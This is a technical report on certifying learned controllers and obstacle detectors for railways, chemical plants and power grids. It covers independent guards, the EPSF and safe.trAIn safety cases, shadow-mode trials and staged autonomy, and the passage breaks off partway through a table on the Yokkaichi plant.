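In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the rails appear 29 pixels apart at 50 metres but about 3 at 500. A one-pixel error at 500 metres could put the end of the path anywhere from 370 to 770 metres away. A train braking at one metre per second squared from 160 km/h needs almost a kilometre to stop. Henon presented the system as a proof of concept, and a real one would combine several kinds of sensor. The method remains promising for problems where the check is both complete and easy.

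### Errors that get past the guard

The case for independent protection is that a safe guard makes the controller's errors harmless. A short formula shows how far this is true:

accidents per year = dangerous errors per year × chance that the guard fails to stop one

A good guard makes the second number small. It does so only for errors it can detect, and the first number still matters.

#### Hazards that the guard cannot sense

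Automatic train protection enforces limits on speed and on how far the train may go, but it cannot detect a fallen tree on the line. On most railways the driver is the only safeguard against such obstacles, so a learned obstacle detector that takes over the driver's lookout has no independent protection behind it. Foreste and colleagues encountered this problem when they assessed the horn. Their safeguards for people on the track included staff training, closing tracks during work, and braking when the perception system detects an obstacle. If that system is learned, the model is itself the protection, which is why projects such as Germany's safe.trAIn have tried to make the safety case for learned obstacle detection directly.

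One option is to keep obstacles off the track, as many driverless metros do with tunnels, fences and platform doors. Foreste and colleagues drew on safety analyses from metros but found the main-line railway too different to use a metro as a reference system. Another option is to run trains slowly. At the same braking rate, a train travelling at 30 km/h stops in about 35 metres, which a simple radar or laser scanner can cover. That speed may be acceptable in a depot, but not on a main line.

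Independent protection is usually easier to provide in a process plant, because pressure, temperature and level are easy to measure and most of the plant's serious hazards show up in one of them.

#### Trips that happen too often

Suppose an interlock fails once in 1,000 demands. If a conventional controller lets the pressure reach the trip point once in ten years, an accident follows about once in 10,000 years. If a learned controller does so every month, an accident follows about once in 83 years with the same interlock. The interlock would also no longer count as rarely used, so the company would have to rate it by failures per hour.

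A learned controller may well push in this direction, because training will move it towards the limit if the most efficient operation is close to it. Engineers can penalise trips during training and set the process's trip point some way above the controller's normal range. They can also count trips. A monthly trip rate can be measured in a short trial, unlike a failure rate of one in a billion hours, so the company can set a maximum rate and withdraw the controller if it trips more often than that.

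Each protective trip may itself be dangerous. When a passenger pulls the alarm on a conventional train, the brakes come on after ten seconds unless the driver acknowledges the alarm. On a driverless train, the acknowledgement might have to come from a control centre, and Foreste and colleagues warned that an automatic stop could be dangerous in a tunnel or with a fire on board. In a plant, an emergency shutdown and the restart that follows subject equipment to conditions it seldom operates in.

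The remedy is a checker that can first restrict the model, then hand over to a conventional controller, and leave the shutdown to the interlock. A burning train can keep going until it reaches a station or rescue point. But this undermines the original division of labour, because a train that must keep moving to be safe depends on the function that regulates traction, and a failure there could strand it in the tunnel. Foreste and colleagues left open whether the driving module should become safety-relevant or another module should take over the traction commands. Keeping a controller out of the safety function is much easier where stopping is always safe.

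#### Sensors and data in common

If a controller and its interlock read the same pressure sensor, both will be wrong when the sensor drifts. Suppose the controller makes one dangerous error a year and the interlock misses one in 1,000 of those errors. With separate sensors, that means an accident about every 1,000 years. If they share a sensor that fails dangerously once a century, that fault alone causes an accident every 100 years, and improving the model or the interlock's logic would barely help.

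The standard answer is to give the guard its own sensor, preferably of a different type. A camera and a radar are better than two cameras, because fog obscures the view of both cameras. CLEARSY's design at least fails safely in fog, since the program finds no rails and so does not report the track as free. The Japanese council asks for special attention to the guard's independence when the guard is software.

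Shared data are harder to notice than shared sensors. Foreste and colleagues accepted that train protection fully controls overspeed, provided its input data are entered correctly. If the automatic driving system and train protection take the train's braking performance from the same wrong record, the train will brake too late and neither system will detect the error. Foreste and colleagues proposed that train protection compare such values with a second source. A company that relies on a guard therefore has to trace the sources of the guard's data as well as its wiring.

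## What must be shown about the data, the training and the model

If a model has no independent protection behind it, as with a learned obstacle detector on a driverless train, the company has to justify the model itself with evidence about its data, training and results.

EPSF's discussion paper sets out four requirements concerning the data, the training and the model. They cover models that advise a person and models, such as a signal reader, that supply information to a conventional program. EPSF left models that make the safety decision themselves for later study, so the paper offers little guidance on a controller that chooses its own actions. EPSF considered some of the requirements already achievable and expected others to need more research. It attached 16 open questions to the requirements.

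### An accuracy level for each output

First, the company must be able to demonstrate an accuracy level for each output within a stated scope of use. For EPSF's obstacle detector, this means separate figures for wrong reports of "no obstacle" and of "smoke". Missed smoke matters too, because if the detector classifies smoke as a rock, the train will stop beside a fire.

The company also has to count errors in a way that reveals the danger. Suppose 100 of a camera's 100,000 images show an obstacle (invented numbers). A detector that always reports "no obstacle" is right in 99.9% of the images but misses every obstacle. The useful figure is therefore the share of obstacles missed. EPSF did not specify how to calculate accuracy, so an applicant would have to settle this with its assessor.

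### Where a model's errors come from

EPSF explained the errors with a model that recognises a "track clear" signal. Imagine every image the camera could take within the scope of use as a point on a map. A boundary separates the images that show a clear signal from all the others, but nobody knows exactly where it runs. Training gives the model a boundary of its own, and the model misreads any image that falls between the two. The gap has three sources:

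- The type of model may be too simple to follow the real boundary.
- The training images may not represent everything the train will meet. They might include no signals in snow, for example.
- Training may stop short of the best parameters. The training program reduces an error score step by step, and in a deep neural network it can settle on values that no small change improves, although much better ones exist elsewhere.

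Hardware can also miscalculate, but EPSF treated that separately because it affects all software.

EPSF wanted the company to justify its choice of model, describe the training, and show that the training and validation data represent real conditions. The company must also run its validation tests on the hardware configuration the train will use. EPSF could not say how to prove that data are representative, how to show that a model's design suits its task, or how many tests are enough.

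Representative data are the most essential of these. If the training and validation images were all taken in summer, the model can pass every test and still fail in winter. EPSF also asked whether a company must prove that training found the best possible parameters. That proof seems unnecessary, because a model with less than optimal parameters is acceptable if its error rate is low enough, and the best fit to the training images does not guarantee good results on new ones.

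### Monitoring, replay and audit

EPSF's second requirement is a monitoring process that maintains the accuracy of each output. Sensors age, a replacement camera may be more sensitive, and a differently tinted windscreen changes every image. The railway can also introduce a type of signal gantry that is absent from the model's training data. EPSF left open whether anyone can track such changes continuously, and whether the model's certification needs periodic review.

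The third requirement is that investigators must be able to reproduce what the model did in an incident or accident. They need the model as it was at the time, so EPSF provisionally concluded that learning must stop before the system enters service. They also need the input data, stored in a robust "black box" recorder.

The company has to decide where in the processing chain to record the data. If it records the data just before they enter the model, investigators can replay the model's decision but may miss a fault in the software that prepared the image. Raw sensor data let them replay the whole chain but take up more storage. EPSF left the choice to the company but required it to justify that choice.

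The last requirement is that people have the skills and tools to examine the model's outputs critically. A specialist team investigating an accident has time to bring in outside experts. But immediately after the accident, someone has to judge quickly whether the model may be to blame, because the railway might need to suspend every identical system.

EPSF left open what training and tools these people would need. It also asked whether a model could reliably detect that it was outside its normal conditions, for instance in thick fog. Such a check would help to enforce the scope of use, but the company would also have to demonstrate that the check was accurate.

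### Japan's eight internal qualities

Japan's plant guidelines divide the evidence more finely, into eight "internal qualities" of a machine-learning component. The scheme comes from the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2022), published by the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research body. AIST's guideline binds only companies that adopt it.

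How much a plant owner must do for each quality depends on the level required of the model. The last column of the table below shows what the owner of a distillation column might record for a learned steam-valve controller.

| Group | Quality | Possible record for the steam valve |
|---|---|---|
| Data design | Sufficiency of problem analysis | The conditions the column meets, such as feed types, start-up and loss of cooling, and which of them are outside the scope of use |
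| Data design | Coverage of distinct cases | The combinations of conditions that need their own data |
| Data | Coverage of datasets | The amount of data for each combination, and how engineers filled the gaps |
| Data | Uniformity of datasets | How closely the mix of conditions in the data matches real operation |
| Model | Correctness of the trained model | Errors on training data and on separate test data |
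| Model | Stability of the trained model | How far the valve setting moves when a temperature reading changes slightly |
| Software and operation | Reliability of the underlying software | Versions of the software libraries and their known faults |
| Software and operation | Maintainability of quality in operation | Who checks the model's errors, how often, and what result triggers action |

AIST's second edition has a ninth quality, adequacy of data, which covers matters such as outliers.

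The two dataset qualities can conflict. If the column loses its cooling for one hour in five years, data that match real operation include only about one such hour in 44,000, and a controller trained on them would learn almost nothing about cooling failures. Engineers can add simulated failures, but the data then no longer match real operation. The company has to record which quality it preferred and why.

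The Japanese list helps a company more with the first two requirements, accuracy and monitoring, than EPSF's paper does. None of its eight qualities specifically covers replaying an accident or explaining an output.

### safe.trAIn's safety target

The German research project safe.trAIn tried to develop such evidence for a driverless regional train. Siemens led the federally funded consortium of manufacturers, research institutes, standards bodies and three TÜV inspection companies from January 2022 to March 2025. Their system had to detect people on the track and large objects that could endanger the passengers. In Siemens Mobility's final report, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß wrote that the partners wanted to show how a safety case could work, not to produce a complete one.

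The partners reviewed more than 80 standards, drafts and other documents. They found too little experience with most of these to say how a company should apply them at a given SIL.

They set a target for the detector as a whole: it may miss at most 1% of dangerous obstacles.

probability of failure on demand = missed obstacles / (missed obstacles + detected obstacles)

The safety experts derived the figure from event trees, which trace how an encounter with an obstacle could develop. Meller and colleagues equated it with SIL 2, though it lies at the least demanding end of that band. They also cited research from 1993 that put a driver's probability of error at 1%. In the conference presentation *safe.trAIn*, Zeller (2025) described the aim as a system "overall as good as driver".

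Setting the target per obstacle was somewhat controversial, as Lennart Kilian of Siemens Mobility acknowledged in a talk at the Safety Critical Systems Club's *New Developments in Rail Safety Systems* seminar in December 2025. Converting the target to an hourly rate shows one reason for doubt. The partners estimated that a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year. If it met exactly one a year, ran for 5,000 hours a year and missed 1% of obstacles, it would miss one every 500,000 hours. That rate is 20 times the European threshold for failures that lead directly to a critical accident. The partners relied on the comparison with a driver instead of that threshold.

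The comparison needs good data on drivers, which are scarce. Tagiew and Balaji (2025) noted this shortage in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* and released 711 measurements from controlled experiments. They recorded drivers' reaction times and distances to the obstacle at different speeds and for obstacles of different sizes and colour contrasts. Such data allow a fairer test than a single error probability, because a driver can detect a tree too late to avoid hitting it.

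The target also does not account for false alarms. A detector that reported an obstacle in every image would meet the target, even though it would prevent the train from moving.

To claim even a 1% miss rate with 95% confidence, the company needs 300 separate obstacles and no misses, by the rule for tests without failures. Several images of the same obstacle count as one test. A hundred trains in ordinary service would take at least three years to meet 300 obstacles.

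### safe.trAIn's safety argument

Zeller divided the argument into five "pillars":

- development processes suited to machine learning
- redundancy, with different sensors and with both learned and conventional detectors
- enough understanding of why the system gives its results
- tests on real and simulated data
- monitoring in service, including detection of objects unlike those in the training data

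The partners intended strength in one pillar to compensate for weakness in another. This is reasonable in principle, but nobody has a formula for how much monitoring makes up for too few tests, so the balance depends on expert judgement.

To organise the evidence, the partners listed 22 "AI safety concerns", problems specific to machine learning that could make a system less safe. For each concern, engineers write a goal, break it into smaller goals for the particular use, set verifiable requirements, and collect evidence. If the concern is inaccurate labels, for example, people inspect the labels on the training images and use software to search for errors. The partners also implemented 20 metrics for judging data and models.

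*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies the method to the project's track detector, which marks the parts of a camera image that show track. It treats inaccurate labels, problems with synthetic data and lack of robustness as especially critical concerns for this detector.

The project did not resolve all three. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, matched 17 of the 22 concerns with suitable methods and considered one irrelevant to obstacle detection. The other four remained open:

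- **Synthetic data.** The partners could not show that the difference between simulated and real images was harmless.
- **Rare cases.** They lacked a method that would reliably find the unusual situations in which the model fails.
- **Uncertainty.** They did not show that they had reduced the model's uncertainty enough or could monitor it reliably in service.
- **Data drift.** Methods for detecting changes in the input data exist, but the partners had not applied them to this system.

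The gap in synthetic data weakens the safety argument most. Test runs on a working railway are difficult and expensive, so the partners had planned to demonstrate safety in a virtual test field. A good result there may not carry over to the track unless simulated images are close enough to real ones.

### What the TÜV companies concluded

TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* reports that the system fell short of the 600-metre detection range required for its intended use. A train travelling at about 125 km/h can stop within that distance if it brakes at one metre per second squared.

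In TÜV Rheinland's final report, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, Röhrig (2025) also found the safety case unconvincing in many respects. The partners had not fully shown that their safety measures worked. Röhrig questioned how they chose the acceptance criteria and thresholds, and whether the tests were numerous and representative enough. Nobody had examined whether the training software was trustworthy, although a fault in it can end up in the model, where it is hard to find.

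The redundancy was also incomplete. Meller and colleagues described an architecture that combined learned and conventional detection paths. Röhrig wrote that the project had considered dissimilar paths but had not implemented them, and that it was unclear whether the combined components performed better than the separate ones. A company could not yet claim credit for redundancy on that evidence.

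These assessors were also partners in the project, and TÜV Rheinland had led the work on its requirements. They were less independent than the assessor of a real application must be, which makes their criticism harder to dismiss. Both TÜV companies still considered the general method promising if developers applied it more thoroughly.

The project's partners added a section, numbered "2½", to the technical safety report for the uncertainties of machine learning, an idea that could be useful in other safety cases. The section covers dangerous errors that testers found and developers could not remove, often because retraining might have caused new ones. An assessor can then judge these known failures openly, instead of finding them spread through the test results.

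Röhrig and TÜV NORD agreed that machine learning changes the assessor's job. Assessors mostly check conventional software against rules. With a learned model, they have to judge an argument written for one particular use, and the verdict depends heavily on their own expertise. Röhrig concluded that the approach could not yet become a general standard. *Safe.trAIn*, a more optimistic account by Fraunhofer IKS, the research institute that led the safety case work, presents the concepts as transferable to other industries. The TÜV findings support transferring the way an argument is organised, but not the evidence itself.

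A narrower use would make the evidence easier to gather. The later AutomatedTrain project covers trips to and from sidings, without passengers and at no more than 40 km/h, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain SystemComponents*. At the same braking rate, a train at that speed stops in about 62 metres. The project also assumes the European Train Control System is fully supervising the train, so its obstacle detector need not guard against collisions with other trains.

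### What the new railway documents add

safe.trAIn contributed to two German specifications, both published in 2025. DIN DKE SPEC 99002 defines terms for AI in railway applications, so that manufacturers, train operators and assessors mean the same thing by them. TÜV Rheinland chaired the group that wrote it. DIN DKE SPEC 99004 gives railways a common way to describe a scope of use, including weather and infrastructure. That makes EPSF's first requirement easier to apply, because an accuracy figure means little if the company and the assessor understand "light fog" differently. Neither a shared vocabulary nor a well-described scope settles how accurate a model must be.

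The 2026 edition of EN 50129 doesn't fill this gap, since its main changes do not concern machine learning. For software, BSI's edition refers developers to EN 50716, which recommends against the technique. A company can still base its safety case on EN 50129, as safe.trAIn did with the previous edition, but it must supply and defend its own evidence about the model.

### Should approval depend on explanations?

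Engineers disagree about whether a company must be able to explain a model's individual outputs before approval, or only when something has gone wrong.

A model can be right for the wrong reasons, which is the case for explaining it before it is used. safe.trAIn's engineers tested whether a model had learned the concepts "person on the rails" and "vehicle on the rails". Both concepts received the same score, and Zeller took this as a sign that the model was responding to a context they shared. Such a model could miss a person who appears without that context, and ordinary tests would not reveal the problem if every test image included the context.

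However, the available explanation methods provide only weak evidence of safety. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. Engineers can measure how much of the highlighted area overlaps the real track, but Röhrig found that conclusions drawn from such maps depend strongly on subjective interpretation. Zeller noted that the concept test has no clear guidelines for setting a pass mark, and that explaining the system end to end is not feasible. Requiring a full explanation of every output would therefore exclude this kind of detector. Good explanations of a small sample of outputs also do not establish how often the model will be wrong on new inputs.

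EPSF made it a condition of authorisation that a model that acts can be audited, mainly to support investigations, but it did not require explanations as part of the demonstration of accuracy. French railway companies report more than 20,000 safety events a year to EPSF, and the industry learns from the minor ones how to prevent accidents. A replay can show investigators that the model misread a signal, but they also need to know why, so that they can find other places where it might happen.

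They can learn some of this without looking inside the model. If they darken the recorded image or remove a reflection and the output changes, they have a likely cause. This supports EPSF's approach, since a company can prove before approval that its recordings and tools allow such experiments.

Explanations of a model's output are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a saliency map shows that a track detector responds mostly to the trees beside the line, the company has good reason to retrain it or test it further. Even if the map shows that it responds to the rails, the company still needs all the tests its accuracy claim requires.

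## Shadow-mode trials and what they can show

In shadow mode, a controller receives live data and computes what it would do, and the company records the result while a person or an existing system stays in charge. This lets the company see, at little risk, how the controller handles live data from a working plant, including late readings and failed sensors. Tests on stored data cannot show this.

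*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places shadow mode after offline tests, simulation and replay, and before a limited deployment with guardrails. European air traffic engineers use the term similarly. *Single Remote Tower Validation Strategy*, a plan for testing a remotely operated airport tower, requires that the new system not interfere with operations or play any active part in them while in shadow mode.

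### How shadow mode differs from other trials

| Trial | Data | What happens to the controller's output | Does the controller meet the results of its own actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Generated by a model of the plant | It changes the simulated plant | Yes, as far as the model is right |
| Replay | Recorded earlier | The company records it | No |
| Shadow mode | Live | The company records it | No |
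| Advisory mode | Live | A person may carry it out | Only when the person accepts |
| Parallel running | Live | It takes effect alongside the old system's output | Yes, within its share of the control |

Parallel running is the arrangement most easily confused with shadow mode. A railway might install new train-detection equipment beside the old and let a train proceed only if both show that the track is clear. The new equipment is then acting, because it can hold a train, even though it cannot let one through by itself.

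Projects often stop at simulation. *Real-Time Location-Aware Demand-Shaping for Power-Constrained AC Railway Corridors* (2026) describes a controller that limits the power trains draw. The paper's results all come from simulation, and it lists the gap between the simulator and a real railway as a limitation.

### Setting up a trial

The controller should get its data from the same sensors, at the same rate and with the same delays as it would in service. If engineers clean the data overnight before the controller sees them, the trial tests the controller only on cleaned recordings.

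During a shadow-mode trial, the learned controller's outputs must not reach the equipment, and they should not be shown to the control-room operator either. An operator who can see a suggestion may follow it, so agreement between the operator and the controller would then prove little.

#### Scoring disagreements

The simplest score is how often the controller agrees with the operator, but it can make the controller look worse or better than it is. Suppose the two agree on 940 of 1,000 decisions. Reviewers look at the other 60 and find that either choice was fine in 40 cases, the operator's was better in 15 and the controller's was better in 5. The controller disagreed with the operator in 6% of decisions but made a worse choice in 1.5%. It helps if reviewers don't know which choice was the operator's when they compare the two. They should also sample the 940 agreements, because the operator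 and the controller may have missed the same problem.

Reviewers see only the outcome of what the operator did. If the operator closed a valve that the controller would have left open, nobody observes what would have happened with it open. Someone has to calculate that outcome, preferably with a different model from the one used to train the controller.

#### How long to run it

A trial should cover at least a full year if demand, weather or feedstock change with the seasons. Catching rare events takes far longer. If a kind of disturbance happens once every five years on average, a six-week trial has about a 2% chance of including one, and a one-year trial 18%. A 95% chance would take 15 years, so the company has to cover such events with simulation and old recordings.

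Recordings may also contain too little useful data. Cassiadoro and colleagues noted that grid data mostly describe normal operation, with only a very small share from the large events that matter most. They also wrote that a new control-room tool can take many years to deploy, and that most of that time is spent on testing.

A shadow-mode trial can run through every season and still miss some changes in conditions. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, saw weekday peak demand fall by 10.4% on average between March and May 2020, during the pandemic. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) gives this as an example of conditions drifting away from a model's training data. A trial that ended in February 2020 would not have shown how a controller performed during that drop.

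#### Deciding when it ends

Before the trial, the company should write down which results will let the controller move to the next stage and which will stop it. Otherwise, it is tempting to end the trial after a good month. For a voltage controller, the criteria might be a usable output in 99.9% of intervals, no proposed setting outside equipment limits, and fewer than one false alarm per shift. If the company retrains the controller, the trial period should start again.

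In *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (2024), a learned controller trains beside an existing one and takes over automatically wherever it estimates that its own action is better. The method worked on a simple task of reaching a target while avoiding an obstacle. On a real plant, the handover would depend on the controller's own estimates, which are part of what a shadow-mode trial is meant to test.

A trial also needs staff. Walter and colleagues describe a machine-learning model that forecast PJM's power exchanges with its neighbours and did very well in tests. PJM ended the project because it had nobody dedicated to evaluating and maintaining the model.

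### What the records can show

Shadow mode is good at finding faults in the connection between the model and the plant, such as a reading in the wrong units, a sensor that drops out, or an answer that arrives too late. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment on upgrades to AI agents operating in a physical setting. Of the faults found before activation, isolated tests found 60% and the shadow stage found the other 40%. One type of fault, instability when the agent retried a failed step, appeared only under live timing and never in the isolated tests.

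The records also give a direct count of false alarms, which affect safety as well as convenience. Cassiadoro and colleagues warned that operators may switch off a tool that keeps raising them.

Shadow mode works best for models that only read a situation. A train passes the same signals whatever a shadow camera reports, and the signalling system can log what each signal displayed, so the company can count every misreading. The hours run in shadow mode can support a failure-rate claim under the 3/T rule. An obstacle detector is harder to score, because there may be no record of a branch that both it and the driver missed.

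### Why a controller can pass and still fail

A model that chooses actions raises a more serious problem, because its actions change what it sees next. In shadow mode they never do.

A hypothetical controller sets the valve that fills a tank (the numbers are invented). The level should stay within 5 percentage points of its target. Developers trained the controller on records from skilled operators, who kept the level very close to the target. The controller's valve setting is slightly too open, enough to raise the level 0.5 points an hour.

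During the shadow trial, the operator sets the valve and the level stays on target. Every hour the log contains the same small difference between the controller's setting and the operator's, however long the trial runs. A reviewer could reasonably call this difference negligible.

In closed loop, the level is 0.5 points high after one hour and 1 point high after two. A good controller would now close the valve a little. This one has almost no training data from high levels and keeps the same setting:

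deviation from target = 0.5 × hours

After 10 hours the level leaves the band.

What the controller does away from the target decides whether the error matters. Here are three controllers with the same error at the target:

| When the level is high, the controller | Change in deviation per hour | Result in closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the valve somewhat | 0.5 − 0.25 × deviation | The level settles 2 points above target |
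| Keeps the same setting | 0.5 | The level leaves the band after 10 hours |
| Opens the valve further | 0.5 + 0.2 × deviation | The level leaves the band after about 5.5 hours |

All three would produce identical shadow records because the level was on target throughout, but only the first is safe to use.

#### Compounding errors

Researchers know this effect from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that such a program influences its own future inputs, which breaks the usual assumption that test data resemble training data. They proved a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the task's length. In the form given by *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), it is roughly:

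extra cost ≤ ε × H²

Here ε is the chance of a wrong action in a situation the expert would have reached, H is the number of steps, and each step can add at most 1 to the total loss. If ε is 0.001 and H is 100, independent mistakes would add up to a loss of about 0.1, but the bound allows 10. One mistake can take the program into unfamiliar situations, where it may get every later step wrong because it cannot return to familiar ones. The 2020 paper also constructs tasks where this compounding is unavoidable, so the bound is not merely pessimistic.

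The tank follows a similar pattern. Its deviation grows in proportion to time, so the sum of the deviation over the hours grows with the square of time.

When an imitator controls valves, which can be set anywhere in a range, its error may grow faster than the 2010 result suggests. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with such actions the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. This is a worst case, and for such stable systems it applies to fairly simple imitators whose output varies smoothly with the input. The paper also shows that plain copying works if the expert's records are spread widely enough over different states.

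That suggests improving the trial as well as the training. Operators could deliberately let the tank drift to 3 points above target, still inside the band, and check which way the shadow controller would move the valve. This test would distinguish the three controllers in the table within an afternoon. The test is much harder on a grid, where operators cannot try every combination of voltages.

A controller that learned by trial and error in a simulator has practised recovering from its own mistakes, so the results on imitation do not apply to it directly. But its shadow trial has the same gap, because the records cover only the states that the operators produced.

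#### Measurements from self-driving cars

Research on cars gives some idea of how much the gap matters. An open-loop test scores a driving model on recorded journeys, and a closed-loop test lets it drive, usually in a simulator. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found that results from the two kinds of test correlated even less well than earlier studies had reported.

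*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result: a newer open-loop score ranked eight driving systems in nearly the same order as the closed-loop test, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. But the part of the score that measures collisions reached only 0.45, which is hard to tell from chance with eight systems. An open-loop score may therefore predict overall driving fairly well but crashes poorly.

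Unusual events are harder still. *LaWanle* (2026) cites closed-loop tests on 28 kinds of safety-critical event, in which the best of 20 learned models succeeded 62% of the time and a rule-based planner succeeded 81% of the time. Models with better open-loop scores did not reliably perform better in closed-loop tests.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends backing any claim with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test. A plant or grid company could do the same by starting closed-loop simulations from states recorded during the shadow trial. A poor shadow result is a good reason to reject a controller, but a controller that does well in shadow mode still needs the closed-loop test.

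### Grid Mind in Jiangsu

The best-documented grid trial comes from State Grid's company in Jiangsu, China. It grew out of Grid Mind, a learned voltage controller that Diao, Wang and colleagues tested in simulation on a standard 14-bus network (*Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). That test was easier than it looked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) found that the controller had learned just two sets of voltage settings, which between them worked in every scenario.

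The company installed a newer version in its control centre in November 2019. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports on its use in Zhangjiagang, a city with 45 substations and about 100 high-voltage lines. Every five minutes the controller received a snapshot of the grid and proposed voltage settings for 12 generators. A conventional power-flow program then calculated what those settings would do. This amounts to shadow mode, though the paper does not use the term. A closed-loop pilot in a small zone was still under way when the paper appeared.

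The results cover 3 December 2019 to 13 January 2020:

- The controller gave valid settings in 99.41% of 7,249 snapshots, which leaves about 43 failures, or one a day.
- Voltage was outside its limits in 1,019 snapshots. The proposed settings would have fixed 1,014 of them completely and improved the other five.
- Power lost in the lines would have fallen by 3.64% on average.

This is good evidence that the data link worked and that the controller could propose sensible settings within milliseconds on a real city's grid. It is much weaker evidence that the controller would work in a closed loop. The program scored each snapshot separately, and the next snapshot came from the grid as it had run without the controller's settings. The reward also contained no penalty for large changes in settings, so a controller that swung the generators' settings up and down every five minutes could have scored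 just as well.

Six weeks of winter data cannot show how the controller would perform under summer demand. At one snapshot every five minutes, the period would have produced about 12,000, so the results cover only about 60% of it. Diao and colleagues used snapshots for which the power-flow calculation reached a solution. If that explains part of the gap, the missing snapshots may include some of the most difficult.

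The trial also did not test a fixed model on new data. The team updated its models twice a week. It made two extra copies of each snapshot, shuffled all the data together and set aside 20% for testing, so about 96% of the test items (1 − 0.2²) would have had an identical copy in the training data. The same power-flow program was used to train the controller and to evaluate its settings, so an error in how the program modelled the grid would not have shown up. The trial compared the controller's results with the grid before any control action, so the figures do not show whether the controller did better than the operators.

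State Grid has since let a learned system act elsewhere. According to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026), a dispatch agent in Xinchang County issued commands on 12 June that ended a reverse flow of solar power by stopping hydropower units and changing how five lines operated. Xinhua mentions no earlier shadow trial.

### Recommendation tools in Europe

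European grid operators have mostly gone from offline analysis to advisory mode. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, gives its operators a program that recommends how to reconnect substations so that lines do not overload the next day. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covered nine substations. The program calculates the power flows for the permitted layouts and searches for good sequences of them. It is not a learned controller, although its developers call it AI.

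TenneT analysed strategies on many past days, compared them with the ones its operators already used, and gave the operators a fixed shortlist, which it planned to update about once a month. Simple changes often cut the load on congested lines by 10–20%. These figures are based on forecasts, which Viebahn and colleagues said are usually flawed. The researchers left checks against real-time data for later. Those checks would measure much of what a shadow trial measures.

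*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up test of the program with all eight senior operators who used it. The operators scored 90 out of 100 on completing tasks and 69.2 on trust. No task included a poor recommendation, so the study could not measure how many the operators would stop.

Other European tools are at a similar or earlier stage. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, wrote that the first AI tools in grid control rooms still only assist a person who decides. NESO, which operates Britain's grid, found that tools for reconfiguring networks were still used only in test environments or for limited control-room support. Advisory mode can be a step towards closed-loop control, as it was for a learned controller at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan.

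### Railways

Railway engineers face the closed-loop problem before they reach a live trial. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), which discusses testing AI-based train systems, rejects plain video as a test input because the surroundings are fixed and the AI cannot control the train's movement. The researchers instead selected video images that matched the train's current state, but had not yet simulated real journeys. They noted that suitable simulators were still rare in the railway sector.

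Using a camera on a train with a driver to shadow-test a model that only reads signals would avoid part of this problem. A shadow trial would show less about a system that also brakes. If the driver brakes for a red signal before the system would have, the trial doesn't test whether the system could stop the train from the speed and distance at which it would have started braking.

### Who requires a trial

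The grid companies chose these trials themselves. State Grid Jiangsu funded its own, and TenneT built its tool under an internal programme for future control rooms. Neither account mentions a regulator requiring a trial. In North America, PRC-012-2 does not require remedial action schemes to spend a period in shadow mode.

North American rules affect when a trial ends. Grid organisations must assess the state of their system at least every 30 minutes. According to Cassiadoro and colleagues, a tool becomes subject to NERC's compliance obligations, including cybersecurity rules, once its outputs inform those assessments. It then needs support around the clock, and the company may have to report itself if the tool is down for more than 30 minutes. A company that lets its operators consult a shadow controller during those assessments may therefore take on these duties without deciding to.

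## Staged autonomy in plants and on railways

A shadow-mode trial cannot show how well a controller handles the results of its own actions, so the company eventually has to let it act. Staged autonomy gives the controller authority in steps, which limits the damage if it performs badly. Before each step, somebody decides what the controller may do, what evidence will end the step, and how a person or a conventional system will take back control.

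The limits may apply to the range of settings, the number of valves, the stretch of track, or the staff who must be present. Companies have chosen these limits themselves in Japanese chemical plants. The US railway regulator approves the steps of some test programmes in writing.

### Yokkaichi: from a simulator to two valves

The fullest account of a learned controller taking over a chemical process comes from a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The chemical company JSR owned the plant when the project began in August 2020, and the business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, supplied the controller.

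One distillation column at the plant separates butadiene, a raw material for rubber, from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. Two valves must keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Rain and snow upset the process, and conventional controllers could not manage it, so operators adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a conference report that Yokogawa sponsored.

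Yokogawa had developed its reinforcement-learning method with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. The company first tried the method on a training rig of three connected water tanks and on a simulated chemical plant, as Yokogawa (2022) reported. At Yokkaichi, the controller then went through five steps:

| Step | What the controller could do | What the companies looked for | How people kept or regained control |
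|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Act on a simulated column | Stable control on past plant data, sensible actions during past problems, a clear energy benefit | Nothing to take back |
| Hand entry, about six months | Propose valve settings | Stable control on live data, product within specification, veteran operators satisfied with the proposals | The operator declines to enter the setting |
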